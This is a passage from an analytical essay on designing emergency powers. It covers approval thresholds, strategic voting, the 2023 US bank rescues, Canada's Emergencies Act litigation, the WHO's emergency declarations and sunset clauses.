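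The rule in the last row has two stages. Either of two reviewers can start the action, and it continues only if two of three fresh reviewers approve. A justified action starts and continues with probability 0.96 × 0.896 = 0.86, and an unjustified one with probability 0.51 × 0.216 = 0.11. A single vote of five reviewers, with three approvals needed, would approve 0.94 of justified actions and 0.16 of unjustified ones, so it is not obviously worse. But the two-stage rule lets the action start as soon as one reviewer approves it, without waiting for five people to vote.

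Acting that quickly means that about half of all unjustified actions begin. If 30 per cent of proposed actions are justified, 55 per cent of those that start are false alarms, compared with 23 per cent of those that continue. This may be acceptable for a water shutdown that the second group can end on Sunday, but it would not be for a mass vaccination that is nearly complete by the time they meet. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman would make continuing an emergency harder still by raising the majority required at each renewal.

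Extra signatures help less when reviewers get their information from the same place. With the shared briefing, a second signature reduces the approval rate for unjustified actions from 0.30 to 0.195, compared with 0.09 when reviewers judge independently. If reviewers always followed the briefing, every rule in the table would approve justified actions at a rate of 0.8 and unjustified ones at 0.3, so five signatures would screen no better than one. A legislature that wants an independent second opinion should therefore give later reviewers their own access to the evidence.

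### Voting against one's own judgement

A threshold can also change how people vote. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), the political economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer studied juries that must be unanimous to convict. Their argument applies equally to reviewers. Suppose three reviewers must all approve an action, the action is as likely to be justified as not, and wrongly approving it is as bad as wrongly rejecting it. One reviewer thinks the action is unjustified. Her vote matters only if the other two approve, since otherwise the action fails anyway. Two honest approvals would put the odds that the action is justified at about 7 to 1, and her own doubts would lower them only to about 2 to 1. She should therefore approve it, against her own judgement.

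If every doubter reasoned this way and always approved, the approvals would contain no information, and a doubter would have no reason to follow them. In equilibrium, each doubter in this example approves about 22 per cent of the time. The three then approve 9 per cent of unjustified actions, compared with 2.7 per cent if they all voted honestly. Feddersen and Pesendorfer proved that under unanimity the chance of convicting an innocent person does not approach zero as the jury grows, although it does under any rule that requires a fixed share of votes below 100 per cent.

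In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory that a unanimity rule can lead people to vote against their own evidence. Each group was assigned a jar of ten balls, either seven red and three blue or seven blue and three red. Each participant privately saw one ball and voted on which colour was in the majority. When one verdict required unanimity, participants whose ball was the other colour still voted for that verdict 36 per cent of the time in groups of three and 48 per cent in groups of six. The theory predicted 31 and 65 per cent.

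People therefore did vote strategically, but in the larger groups they did so less than predicted. If everyone else voted with their ball, the observed rates of strategic voting imply a wrong unanimous verdict in about 17 per cent of cases for three voters and 7 per cent for six, whereas the predicted rates imply an increase from 14 to 19 per cent. The experiment supports the idea that unanimity makes people suppress their doubts, but gives much less support to the claim that larger unanimous groups are dangerous.

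Real reviewers can also talk to each other. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011), Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv ran a similar experiment with groups of nine under simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity. When participants could not communicate, the three rules led to clearly different outcomes. When they could exchange messages, they mostly revealed what they had seen, the differences between the rules shrank and decisions improved under all three. Officials may be less open than these participants, because admitting doubts can damage their careers. A unanimous vote also has much better grounds when nine people have pooled separate observations than when they have all read the same briefing.

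The voting rule affects how long a committee deliberates. In *Deliberating Collective Decisions* (2018), Jimmy Chan, Alessandro Lizzeri, Wing Suen and Leeat Yariv modelled a committee that keeps gathering information until enough members vote for one of two options. Requiring a larger majority led to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions. Under simple majority, impatient members had more influence over when to stop. But the modelled committee needs the same majority to reject a proposal as to adopt it. Under most emergency laws, nothing happens until enough people approve, so a member who opposes a measure can block it by continuing to deliberate.

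### The systemic risk exception

American law on failing banks combines several of these approvals. When a bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) takes it over and protects each depositor's money up to $250,000. Since 1991 it has had to use the method that costs its insurance fund least, and it may not protect money above that limit if doing so would add to the fund's losses. The *systemic risk exception* lets the government set this rule aside.

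The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) lists the conditions for the exception. At least two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the board of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, must recommend it in writing. The Treasury secretary, after consulting the president, must then find that the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability and that the FDIC's action would avoid or reduce the harm. The secretary must document the decision and notify Congress within three days. The FDIC must recover any loss through a special charge on banks, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), formerly the General Accounting Office, must review what happened. *Public Law 119-101* (2026), approved in July, broadened that review and also required the failed bank's regulator to report to Congress on its own supervision.

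On paper, the exception is very hard to use. The Federal Reserve's board has seven seats and the FDIC's has five, so with no vacancies a two-thirds majority takes five votes at the Federal Reserve and four at the FDIC. If every member and the secretary were independent reviewers with the error rates used above, they would approve about half of justified rescues and fewer than one in 3,000 unjustified ones. In March 2023, however, they approved the exception in about two days.

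California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday 10 March 2023, and New York's closed Signature Bank that Sunday. About 88 per cent of deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and 67 per cent at Signature were above the insured limit. According to GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), staff at the FDIC and the Federal Reserve spent the weekend collecting figures on withdrawals from other banks. They concluded that if large depositors lost money, depositors at other banks would withdraw theirs, and they expected banks to cut lending and businesses to miss payrolls. Both agencies' boards voted unanimously for the systemic risk exception, and the Treasury secretary invoked it for both banks on Sunday.

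The two boards and the Treasury secretary were unanimous, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the decision was right because they did not judge independently. The two agencies' staff worked together, and the FDIC's lawyers sent their materials to the Treasury and other regulators before the FDIC board met. Sharing was sensible because nobody had time to collect the withdrawal figures twice. The Treasury also got some information of its own from bank filings, asset managers and a venture capital trade association, although the venture capital industry had an interest in a rescue because of its close ties to Silicon Valley Bank's depositors.

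This decision would have been difficult to split into two stages. A guarantee that might lapse after a week would give depositors a reason to withdraw their money before then, and the FDIC cannot easily recover money it has already paid out. A body has to get the approvals before it takes an action it cannot reverse.

GAO concluded that the guarantee had probably helped prevent further instability, but it could not say how much, partly because the Federal Reserve announced an emergency lending programme at the same time. The Congressional Research Service puts the FDIC's loss at $16.7 billion, which the FDIC charged to 110 banks with large uninsured deposits. The Service also says that other banks might have survived without the guarantee. Neither the audit nor the cost shows whether the weekend's decision was a false alarm, so nobody can calculate the rule's error rates from its record.

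Officials can agree to use a power more widely than the legislature intended. The government has invoked the exception six times, five of them in the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009. None of those five involved a bank that the FDIC had taken over, and two were for programmes open to healthy banks. In 2010 Congress restricted the exception to failed banks that the FDIC has taken over.

### Clearer triggers or stricter courts

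The law doesn't say how severe the harm to the economy must be, so the people voting have to decide that themselves. Samer Saffarini argued in the *Virginia Law Review Online* in 2025 that courts should police such vague powers. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Saffarini expected that regulators who might lose in court would stop "crying wolf", and that banks would take fewer risks because they would be less confident of a rescue.

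Menon (2026), in *Clarity Before Crisis*, replies that courts are too slow, because a bank run can be over in hours and a judge will usually rule after it has ended. He also thinks that regulators who fear losing in court will hesitate when the threat is real. Both writers want regulators to be able to act decisively in a true emergency, but they disagree about whether the prospect of a lawsuit would prevent mainly false alarms or justified actions as well. Menon's most relevant evidence is a study of pandemic rules. Courts struck down many of them, and agencies eventually issued fewer replacements, but the study doesn't show how many of the rules that agencies didn't issue would have been justified.

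Menon wants Congress to write the triggers, permitted measures and time limits into law before a crisis. He points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control a material's distribution in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without causing serious disruption and hardship in that market. A clear trigger should make each reviewer more accurate if the facts it names are good signs of danger.

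However, the next crisis may not be on the list. Menon accepts that regulators would lose some freedom, but thinks the confidence to act within clear limits is worth it. The Federal Reserve's emergency lending gives him some support. Congress added conditions to that power in 2010, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Federal Reserve still responded aggressively in the pandemic and again in 2023. But those conditions let officials judge whether an emergency existed, which a fixed list of events would not.

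Congress could also demand stronger proof. The second part of the secretary's finding is that the FDIC's action "would" avoid or reduce the harm. A bill in the previous U.S. Congress would have required an action "that can be shown to" do so. Read strictly, that wording would have ruled out the guarantee of March 2023, because even GAO, with almost two years to investigate, could not separate the guarantee's effect from that of the lending programme.

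## Who may declare an emergency, and on what evidence

Most emergency powers require an official to make a finding first, as the health director does in the invented town. For example, the Treasury secretary had to make a finding about the harm American officials were trying to prevent before they could protect every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank.

An emergency law has to settle who may declare an emergency, how strong the evidence must be, and who can overturn the declaration. A legislature can be strict about one of these and lax about the others. It could let a health director shut off a town's water on her own authority, but only after a positive laboratory test, in which case residents would keep drinking the water until the result arrived. Or it could let her act on suspicion and let a judge lift the shutdown before the result arrived. These choices affect one another, because a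 strict standard of evidence achieves little if nobody may check whether the official met it, and a judge can check very little if the law requires only the official's opinion.

### The Roman dictatorship

When the Roman Republic faced an invasion or a revolt, the Senate could advise the consuls, the two chief magistrates, to appoint a dictator. One consul then named somebody else to the post. The dictator commanded everyone, including the consuls, and had to step down when he finished his task or after six months, whichever came first.

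In *The Law of the Exception* (2004), the political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino point out that in the Roman republic the consuls declared the emergency but a dictator received the power. This gave the consuls a reason not to exaggerate a threat, since they lost authority for as long as the dictator held office. Many modern constitutions lack this protection. Under Article 16 of the French constitution, the president consults several other office-holders, decides that a grave crisis exists, and takes the extra powers himself. Charles de Gaulle did so in April 1961, when generals in Algiers rebelled. The rebellion collapsed within days, but he kept the powers until the end of September.

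Separating the two roles has a drawback, because the person who must make the declaration may be out of reach. In 217 BC Hannibal destroyed a Roman army at Lake Trasimene. One consul died in the battle, and the other was away from Rome with his troops. According to the historian Livy, only a consul could name a dictator, so the people elected one instead. The arrangement also depended on commanders respecting it. Sulla took Rome by force and became dictator in 82 BC with no time limit, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

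In a parliamentary system the cabinet usually leads the majority in the legislature, so it is hard to find anyone independent to declare an emergency on its behalf. Most such countries let the cabinet declare the emergency and involve others afterwards.

### Two emergency laws compared

Britain and Canada both do this, but they ask their governments for different things.

| | Britain: Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Canada: Emergencies Act 1988, for a public order emergency |
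|---|---|---|
| Who makes the finding | The monarch on ministers' advice, or a senior minister alone if that would cause serious delay | The Governor General on the cabinet's advice, after consulting the affected provinces |
| What counts as an emergency | A threat of serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or to security through war or terrorism | A threat to Canada's security, as defined in its intelligence law, that is serious enough to be a national emergency |
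| Standard of evidence | The person making the rules is "satisfied" that the emergency exists or is about to, and that the need is urgent | The cabinet believes "on reasonable grounds" that the emergency exists and requires special temporary measures |
| Existing laws | Must be too slow, too uncertain or possibly too weak | Must be unable to deal with the situation effectively |
| Parliament | Both Houses must approve the rules within seven days of receiving them | The government must give its reasons within seven sitting days, and either House can end the emergency |
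| Later review | Courts | Courts, a parliamentary committee and a compulsory public inquiry |

Britain's definition covers more kinds of danger, and its standard of evidence looks weaker because "satisfied" describes the minister's state of mind, while "reasonable grounds" refers to the evidence. Courts have not always respected this difference. During the Second World War, a British regulation let the home secretary detain people if he had "reasonable cause to believe" they had hostile associations. In *Liversidge v. Anderson*, most of the judges held that it was enough for him to think he had reasonable cause. Lord Atkin dissented, and later judges came to accept his view. *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), a commentary on the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, says common law courts normally defer by reflex when they review declarations of emergency.

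In March 2020 British ministers ordered the first lockdown under a public health law from 1984, not the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The 1984 law let a minister make urgent rules at once and seek Parliament's approval within 28 days. Parliament also passed a new Coronavirus Act in less than a week. Ministers argued that they had seen the pandemic coming and had time to legislate, so a court might have ruled that they could not rely on the 2004 Act, which was meant for sudden events. Jonathan Sumption, a retired Supreme Court judge, thought the 2004 Act was the right law to use, and suspected that ministers avoided it because it gave Parliament more control. The Court of Appeal later ruled that the 1984 law authorised the lockdown.

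A strict emergency law protects people only if the government has no easier way to do the same thing. Slovakia's constitution provides for four states of emergency, each with its own conditions. But in March 2020 the country's Public Health Authority closed shops and banned public events through measures of its own. The Constitutional Court at first refused to review these measures because it regarded them as administrative acts, which were a matter for other courts. It began reviewing them only after parliament changed their legal form.

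### Canada's test case

Canada's previous emergency law required almost no evidence. Under the War Measures Act, a government proclamation was "conclusive evidence" that a war, invasion or insurrection existed, so no court could review whether one did. Parliament replaced the law in 1988, after criticism of its use during a 1970 crisis in Quebec. The Federal Court of Appeal's *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) recounts how the new law's wording developed. The first draft would have let the cabinet act if it was "of the opinion" that an emergency existed. Parliament changed this to belief on "reasonable grounds", and made similar changes in about twenty places. The responsible minister, Perrin Beatty, explained that this would let people challenge a declaration in court.

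No government used the new law until 2022. On 28 January that year, protesters arrived in Ottawa in hundreds of vehicles to oppose pandemic rules, including a vaccination requirement for truckers crossing the border. They blocked the centre of the city for more than three weeks, while others blocked several border crossings. On 13 February the cabinet left the decision to the prime minister, Justin Trudeau. The country's most senior civil servant recommended using the law, and on 14 February the Governor General declared an emergency on Trudeau's advice.

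The government banned certain assemblies that were likely to breach the peace, and ordered banks to freeze the accounts of people who took part. The banks froze about 257. The House of Commons approved the declaration on 21 February, and the government revoked it two days later, before the Senate had voted.

Ministers had conflicting evidence. Extremists had joined the protests, and on 14 February police near the border crossing at Coutts, Alberta, seized 14 firearms and arrested 11 people, charging four with conspiracy to commit murder. But the country's intelligence service had never judged the protests to be a threat to security as the law defines it. The head of the federal police had written that officers had not yet used all the tools available. She later testified that she had been unable to present this view, or the plan for policing the protests, at the ministers' crisis meeting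 on 13 February. The blockade at the busiest crossing had ended that day, after a court injunction and a police operation. The Coutts arrests showed both that the danger was real and that the police could act against it under ordinary law.

The compulsory inquiry, led by the judge Paul Rouleau, heard from Trudeau and eight other ministers. In February 2023 Rouleau concluded, with some reluctance, that the government had met the legal threshold. In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court concluded that it had not, and in January 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously agreed with Mosley. The court's short public summary, *2026 FCA 6* (2026), explains that the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe there was a security threat or a national emergency, or that existing laws could not resolve the situation. The court also found that the government had violated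 freedom of expression by making people criminals for attending a protest, even if they were peaceful. It found that the orders to banks had led to unreasonable searches, because banks had to disclose customers' property without a warrant.

CityNews' *Feds appealing use of Emergencies Act during 'Freedom Convoy' at Supreme Court* (2026) reports that the government has appealed, arguing that the measures were targeted, proportional and limited in time. On 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, including cross-appeals by two civil liberties groups. The court's docket, *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026), lists filing deadlines up to May 2027 but no hearing date. A final ruling on whether the declaration was lawful may therefore come more than five years after it ended.

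### How the inquiry and the courts could disagree

The parties in court largely agreed about what had happened. They disagreed about whether those events met the conditions in the law.

Rouleau thought that words such as "threat" and "serious" were broad enough for reasonable people to disagree about them. The Federal Court of Appeal replied that Parliament had narrowed them by borrowing a definition from the law on the intelligence service. The relevant part of that definition required activities directed towards, or supporting, the threat or use of serious violence for a political, religious or ideological aim. The government argued that "serious" violence meant anything beyond minor acts such as throwing tomatoes at politicians, but the judges thought that violence against people had to involve at least bodily harm. Three of the five reasons in the government's proclamation concerned the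 economy, trade relations and the supply of goods. The court observed that Parliament could have included economic threats in the definition but had not.

The judges also distinguished the conditions for declaring an emergency from the choice to declare one. Once the conditions are met, the cabinet has wide discretion, because it must weigh many interests while events are moving quickly. The conditions are legal tests, and the court did not relax them even though the cabinet was taking precautions. It saw no reason why the cabinet should need less evidence to ban assemblies and create new crimes than the intelligence service needs to begin an investigation.

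Rouleau's inquiry had to examine the circumstances that led to the declaration and how the government used its powers, while the courts had to decide whether the declaration was lawful. His conclusions did not bind the courts. Courts normally consider only the material the decision-maker had, but in this case they admitted some of the inquiry's evidence.

The government tried to keep that evidence out by arguing that the Governor General, not the cabinet, had made the decision. The Federal Court of Appeal called this a fiction, since she has to follow the cabinet's advice. Had the argument succeeded, the court would have seen little more than the formal orders, the government's published explanation and certificates keeping everything else secret. What a court can learn about a decision therefore depends partly on who the law says made it.

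Mosley admitted that he had at first leaned towards finding the declaration reasonable, and that he might have supported it if he had been in cabinet. The appeal judges thought this irrelevant, because judges in the government's position would sometimes make mistakes too. They did not claim that the threat was imaginary. A declaration can respond to a genuine danger and still be unlawful, for instance because the police could have dealt with it using the powers they already had. The rulings therefore do not show that the February 2022 declaration was a false alarm, though Rouleau's report does not rule that out.

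### Fixed triggers and open standards

A legislature can define an emergency by a fixed trigger, such as a number of cases or a measured level of contamination, or by an open standard, such as "serious danger to public health". In the town, the law might let the director shut off the water whenever ten people in one district have the same stomach infection within three days of a pipe break. With eleven patients, she could act immediately on Friday, and the council could check her decision by counting them. But if a tanker spilled solvent into the reservoir, the trigger would not apply, however many people were at risk. An open standard would cover the solvent, but it would also let a nervous director close the supply after three cases, and the council would then have to debate whether three were enough.

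The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that rules take more effort to write, because legislators have to work out the answer in advance, while standards take more effort to apply, because officials and courts have to work it out each time. Rules are therefore more worthwhile for situations that recur often. A national agency with hundreds of water alerts a year can learn where to set a trigger. A parliament preparing for something that has never happened has no such record, so any trigger it sets may be little better than a guess.

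Officials can also manipulate a trigger if they control the measurement. A director can delay testing the patients to keep the supply open, or test more of them to get it closed. Under an open standard, she would have to defend her choice about testing as well as the rest of her decision.

Canada's emergency law uses a fairly precise definition of a security threat that was originally meant to restrain an intelligence service. Justice Mosley had some sympathy with critics who thought the definition was badly suited to emergency powers, but he could not rewrite it. Its precision also allowed the courts to review the declaration closely. The Federal Court of Appeal accepted that the government's argument for more deference might have succeeded if Parliament had left the term undefined.

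A law can combine a fixed list of dangers with questions for judging unfamiliar ones. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty on disease outbreaks, governments must report a single case of smallpox or of a new type of human influenza, whatever they think of the danger. For an unfamiliar event, officials ask whether its effects are serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread abroad and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade. They must report it if the answer to any two of these four questions is yes. The list makes it hard for a government to justify not reporting the best-known dangers, and the questions cover some that are not on it.

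Legislators could use the same combination for emergency powers. They might let an official act alone when a listed trigger occurs, and require a second signature or an early review when she relies on the open standard. She could still respond to the solvent, but with less freedom where her judgement is hardest to check.

### Two complaints about the World Health Organization

In 2005, member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, revised the International Health Regulations to let the agency's director-general declare an international health emergency. The standard is open-ended, requiring an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and potentially requires a coordinated international response. The director-general consults a committee of outside experts but makes the decision herself. She can then issue recommendations,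 which no country has to follow.

Margaret Chan was director-general of the World Health Organization during both the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic. Critics thought she had acted too readily on influenza and too late on Ebola.

Margaret Chan, the WHO's director-general, declared an emergency over a new influenza virus on 25 April 2009 and announced the highest phase of pandemic alert in June. The phases were a fixed trigger based on how widely the virus was spreading between people in different regions, and did not measure how ill it made them. Most patients had a mild illness. Some governments had vaccine contracts that took effect when the WHO declared a pandemic, and critics suspected that drug companies had influenced its advisers. The WHO made this suspicion harder to disprove by keeping secret the names of nearly all the members of its emergency committee. Harvey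 Fineberg, who had co-written the history of the 1976 swine flu programme, led the official review. It found no evidence of wrongdoing, but criticised the secrecy and the lack of a consistent measure of severity.

In March 2014 Guinea reported an outbreak of Ebola, which kills about half the people it infects. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned in June that the epidemic was out of control. Margaret Chan, the director-general of the World Health Organization, declared an emergency on 8 August, after more than 900 people had died. An independent panel later called the delay unjustifiable. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

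The cases behind these complaints exposed problems that no change of threshold would solve. In 2009 the trigger did not measure severity, and in 2014 the WHO had months of reports but was unwilling to act on them. The complaints could also reflect the trade-off between false alarms and missed threats. The 2009 criticism may even have contributed to the delay in 2014, because officials who have just been criticized for a false alarm have a reason to wait for stronger evidence.

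In *Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola*, Heath (2016) attributes the failures to a tension between expertise and political decision. The WHO's claim to authority depends mainly on scientific knowledge, but its leaders have to make political choices before the science is complete, and their decisions can end up convincing neither scientists nor politicians. Heath argues that the WHO cannot adequately justify its finding that an emergency exists, its choice of policies, or the influence it gives to a small and insulated group of advisers. Long deliberation, the usual way to reconcile experts and politicians, often seems unavailable in a disaster.

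Heath proposes three design principles. *Managed decentralisation* means sharing emergency decisions among several authorities while a central body coordinates them. *Epistemic openness* means letting in knowledge and criticism from beyond the usual experts. *Forced dissent* means making sure somebody argues against the prevailing view. An organisation could introduce forced dissent quickly. For example, it could have one committee member write a page against the proposed decision and publish it with the decision. In June 2014 that member would have argued for acting. Decentralisation is riskier for diseases that cross borders, since a country that reacts late also endangers its neighbours.

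In July 2022, nine members of the committee on mpox, a viral disease, opposed declaring an emergency and six supported it. Chan's successor, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one anyway. Governments could see that he had made the decision himself and could ask him to defend it. That makes for better accountability than a unanimous recommendation from little-known committee members, though it doesn't show that he was right.

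Member states amended the regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025 for countries that had not rejected them. The United States was among the countries that rejected them. The amendments create a higher level of alert, a *pandemic emergency*, for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, exceeding the capacity of health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. The disease must also require rapid and closer international action. This definition addresses part of the complaint about 2009, because wide spread alone is no longer enough for the highest level. It does less to address the delay in 2014. The director-general can act on a high risk before the harm occurs, but the definition sets no numerical threshold for "high". The new level is also above the existing emergency, whereas a level below it might have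 served as an earlier warning.

### Whether law can bind a government in a crisis

The German jurist Carl Schmitt would have considered such definitions irrelevant. In *Political Theology* (1922), he defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, a situation in which normal law no longer applies. He argued that legislators cannot foresee what an extreme emergency will look like or what ending it will require, so someone must decide without legal guidance. In his view, that person holds the real power in the state. Schmitt joined the Nazi party in 1933, and his critics often treat his career as an argument against his theory.

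A better reply is that Schmitt concluded too much from the fact that legislators can't list every emergency. They can still decide who declares one, how long the powers last and who hears the explanation. Rome did so without defining emergencies at all. Schmitt could answer that Sulla ignored those limits as soon as he had an army in the city. That is true, but an army can overthrow ordinary law too, so the example does not show that emergency law in particular is useless.

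In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the American legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue on more practical grounds that judges and legislators should defer to the government in an emergency, because it has more information and can act faster. They accept that the government will make mistakes, but see no reason to expect judges to correct more mistakes than they add. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that law no longer constrains American presidents much in any case, and that elections and public opinion do instead.

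The Canadian case gives Posner and Vermeule some support. No court stopped the government in February 2022, and by the time Mosley ruled, the emergency had been over for almost two years. But a court that rules later does not slow the government down, so the argument from speed does not apply to it. The argument from information is weaker too, because by then the judges had read the police email and the intelligence assessments. Voters learned about much of this material because the law required an inquiry, and politics cannot restrain a government unless voters have such information. Posner and Vermeule could still reply that a government that expects a strict court will hesitate in the next emergency, much as Menon feared bank regulators would.

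The legal scholar Oren Gross accepts that officials may have to exceed their powers but does not want judges to stretch the law to permit this. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he proposes that officials who think they must break the law should do so openly, explain what they did and ask the public to ratify it. Ratification might come through a statute, a pardon, a jury's refusal to convict or an election. If the public refuses, the officials face the ordinary penalties. This keeps the exception out of the law, where it might become a precedent, and gives officials a personal reason to be sure the danger is real.

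Suppose the health director had no power over the water and shut it off anyway. Under Gross's proposal, she would admit on Thursday that she had acted illegally, and the council would decide whether to protect her. This is a demanding form of accountability, but it works best when the people judging her also went without water. If she had cut off only one unpopular district, the rest of the town might forgive her. A frightened public may also approve almost anything, and an official who expects approval has little to fear from breaking the law. Gross also relies on officials to confess, although they have often taken the power to act in secret.

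The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have tested some of both sides' claims about how governments behave by comparing countries. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers*, they report that nine out of ten constitutions contain explicit emergency provisions. After allowing for the severity of the disaster, they found that natural disasters killed more people where those provisions gave the government greater advantages, which is the opposite of what we would expect if speed and discretion save lives. They also found worse effects on human rights where it was easier to declare an emergency. They thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power.

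These correlations do not rule out other explanations. A country with weak public services, for example, may both lose more people in an earthquake and have a constitution that favours its president. Still, the findings make it harder to assume that a government with more freedom will use it to protect people. *States of Emergency, Simultaneous Overreach and Underreach and the COVID-19 Pan(dem)ic* (Steuer, 2023) cites a later article by Bjørnskov and Voigt, which suggests that some leaders declared emergencies during the pandemic more to gain extra discretion than to respond to the disease.

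A government can also fail by doing too little. The legal scholars David Pozen and Kim Lane Scheppele call it *executive underreach* when a leader sees a serious threat coming, has the means to reduce it and refuses to try. A government can declare an emergency and still do too little. Steuer argues that Slovakia's government did both too much and too little during the COVID-19 pandemic, and gave few reasons for imposing or lifting its restrictions. Slovakia won praise for its first response in 2020 and criticism for failing to contain the later waves.

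Rules about who may declare an emergency don't help when a leader doesn't want to declare one, and neither does a court that can only strike down what a government has done. A trigger that *requires* action might help, because a leader who ignored it would be breaking a rule, and anyone could check this. But legislators would also have to accept its false alarms, including those that an official with discretion would have avoided.

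## Expiry dates and votes to renew

Emergencies can also last too long, because the official who declared one may not want to end it. Legislatures guard against this with a *sunset clause*, a provision that ends a law or power on a set date unless somebody renews it.

Suppose the invented town's council votes on extending the seven-day shutdown while one of its nine members is ill, and the other eight split evenly. The director's supporters don't have the majority they need to extend it, so the water comes back on. If the shutdown had no end date, her opponents would need a majority to end it, and the same tie would keep the water off.

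The difference is greater when several bodies must agree before a law can change. In the first American Congress, Elbridge Gerry argued that a tax law without an expiry date would let the president or a single house block its repeal. If a president supports a permanent law, its opponents need two thirds of each house to repeal it over a veto, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes. If the law has an expiry date, a bare majority of either house can end it by refusing to renew it.

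### What legislators learn, and who gains power

The fullest analysis of such laws is *Temporary Legislation* by the legal scholar Jacob Gersen (2007), who points out that temporary and permanent laws formally differ only in what happens if nobody acts. He separates the effort of passing a law from the effort of defending it afterwards. Suppose a permanent law takes 100 hours of bargaining to pass and 15 hours a year to protect from repeal. A three-year version takes 70 hours to pass and 60 to renew, and nobody tries to repeal it in between. Over three years, the permanent law takes 145 hours and the temporary one 130. If defending the permanent law takes only 5 hours a year, its total falls to 115, less than the temporary law's. Gersen concludes that neither form always takes more effort, but that a temporary law leaves more of the work to a later legislature.

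He also expects better decisions, because legislators know at least as much at the second vote as at the first. The second vote matters most when the first decision is likely to be wrong, as it often is with a new risk. Frightened voters may demand immediate action, and a temporary law lets politicians respond without committing the country for decades. Lobbyists also have a reason to be honest, because they will need the same legislators' support again at renewal.

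Gersen warns that legislators may examine a bill less carefully because it is temporary, and that they may ignore what they learn. Congress, for example, kept extending a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. An expiry date can also distort the evidence. If a two-year rule requires landlords to replace old pipes, some will wait for it to lapse, and the town council may wrongly conclude that the rule doesn't work. Temporary laws are therefore better suited to waiting for outside evidence, such as scientific research, than to testing how people would behave under a permanent law.

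Gersen thinks politics is probably the main reason legislators use expiry dates. An expiry date lets today's majority decide what a future majority must spend time on, though the future majority can then rewrite the law. It also gives Congress power over the agencies that carry out the law, since they will need its permission to continue. It helps opponents at renewal but may hurt them when the bill is first considered. Gersen notes anecdotal evidence that a permanent bill is easier to stop than an otherwise identical temporary one. A sunset clause can therefore help a doubtful measure pass, and people may depend on the measure by the time it expires.

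### Majorities that rise with each renewal

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Bruce Ackerman proposed a stronger version, in which each renewal needs more votes than the last. He thought terrorists could kill huge numbers of people but could not replace the government of a mature democracy. He thought the greater danger was that politicians would reassure the public by restricting freedom permanently, and he returned to this fear of a lasting, widespread loss of rights in *This Is Not a War* (Ackerman, 2004).

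| Period | Who must agree | Senators who could end it, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First week or two | The president alone | None |
| Next two months | A majority of legislators | 50 |
| Next two months | 60 per cent | 41 |
| Next two months | 70 per cent | 31 |
| Every two months after that | 80 per cent | 21 |

An emergency with the steady support of 65 per cent of legislators would last a little over four months, and one with 75 per cent support would last a little over six. Like the earlier two-stage approval, the scheme makes starting an action easier than continuing it, but it has more stages. Ackerman drew on South Africa's constitution, which requires a 60 per cent vote for every extension after the first.

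In the final stage, 21 senators could end a measure that the other 79 thought necessary. Ackerman answers that the police could still investigate and prosecute under ordinary criminal law. A president who will later need 80 votes also has a reason to use his powers sparingly. The argument about ordinary law is more convincing for terrorism than for an epidemic, where ordinary law may not allow anyone to close a building, although six months is usually long enough to pass a law that does.

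A president might also announce a new threat just before a vote, or let one emergency lapse and declare another, which would lower the threshold for approval back to a simple majority. Ackerman would allow a declaration only after an actual attack, so that secret intelligence alone could not justify one. He would also give the opposition a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, so that it could check what the president told them. Requiring an attack would reduce false alarms, but it would also keep the government from using emergency powers to prevent the first strike.

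Ackerman recognised that officials with an emergency procedure available might use it for moderate crises. He preferred that risk to leaving the matter to judges, who tend to permit too much during a crisis and regret it decades later. Adrian Vermeule, who favours deference to governments in emergencies, criticised the scheme in *Self-Defeating Proposals*. The scheme could defeat itself if Congress adopted it as an ordinary statute, because a later Congress could repeal it by simple majority during the kind of panic it was meant to restrain.

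### America's national emergencies

In 1973 a Senate committee found that four outdated national emergencies were still in effect. The journalist Becky Little recounts that Franklin Roosevelt had declared one over banking in 1933, Harry Truman had declared another, and Richard Nixon had declared the other two. Congress ended all four through the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains that under this law an emergency lapses after a year by default. But the president can renew it by publishing a notice, without a vote in Congress.

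Congress had kept a separate power to end an emergency at any time, by a resolution of both houses that the president could not veto. It lost this power because of *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case that the Supreme Court decided in June 1983. The House of Representatives had overruled a decision to let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country. The Court held that Congress could change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president, who could veto it. In 1985, Congress amended the National Emergencies Act to require the same procedure for its resolutions ending an emergency.

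| Type of measure | If Congress does nothing | What opponents need if the president wants to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent law | It continues | Two thirds of both houses |
| Law with an expiry date | It ends | A majority of either house |
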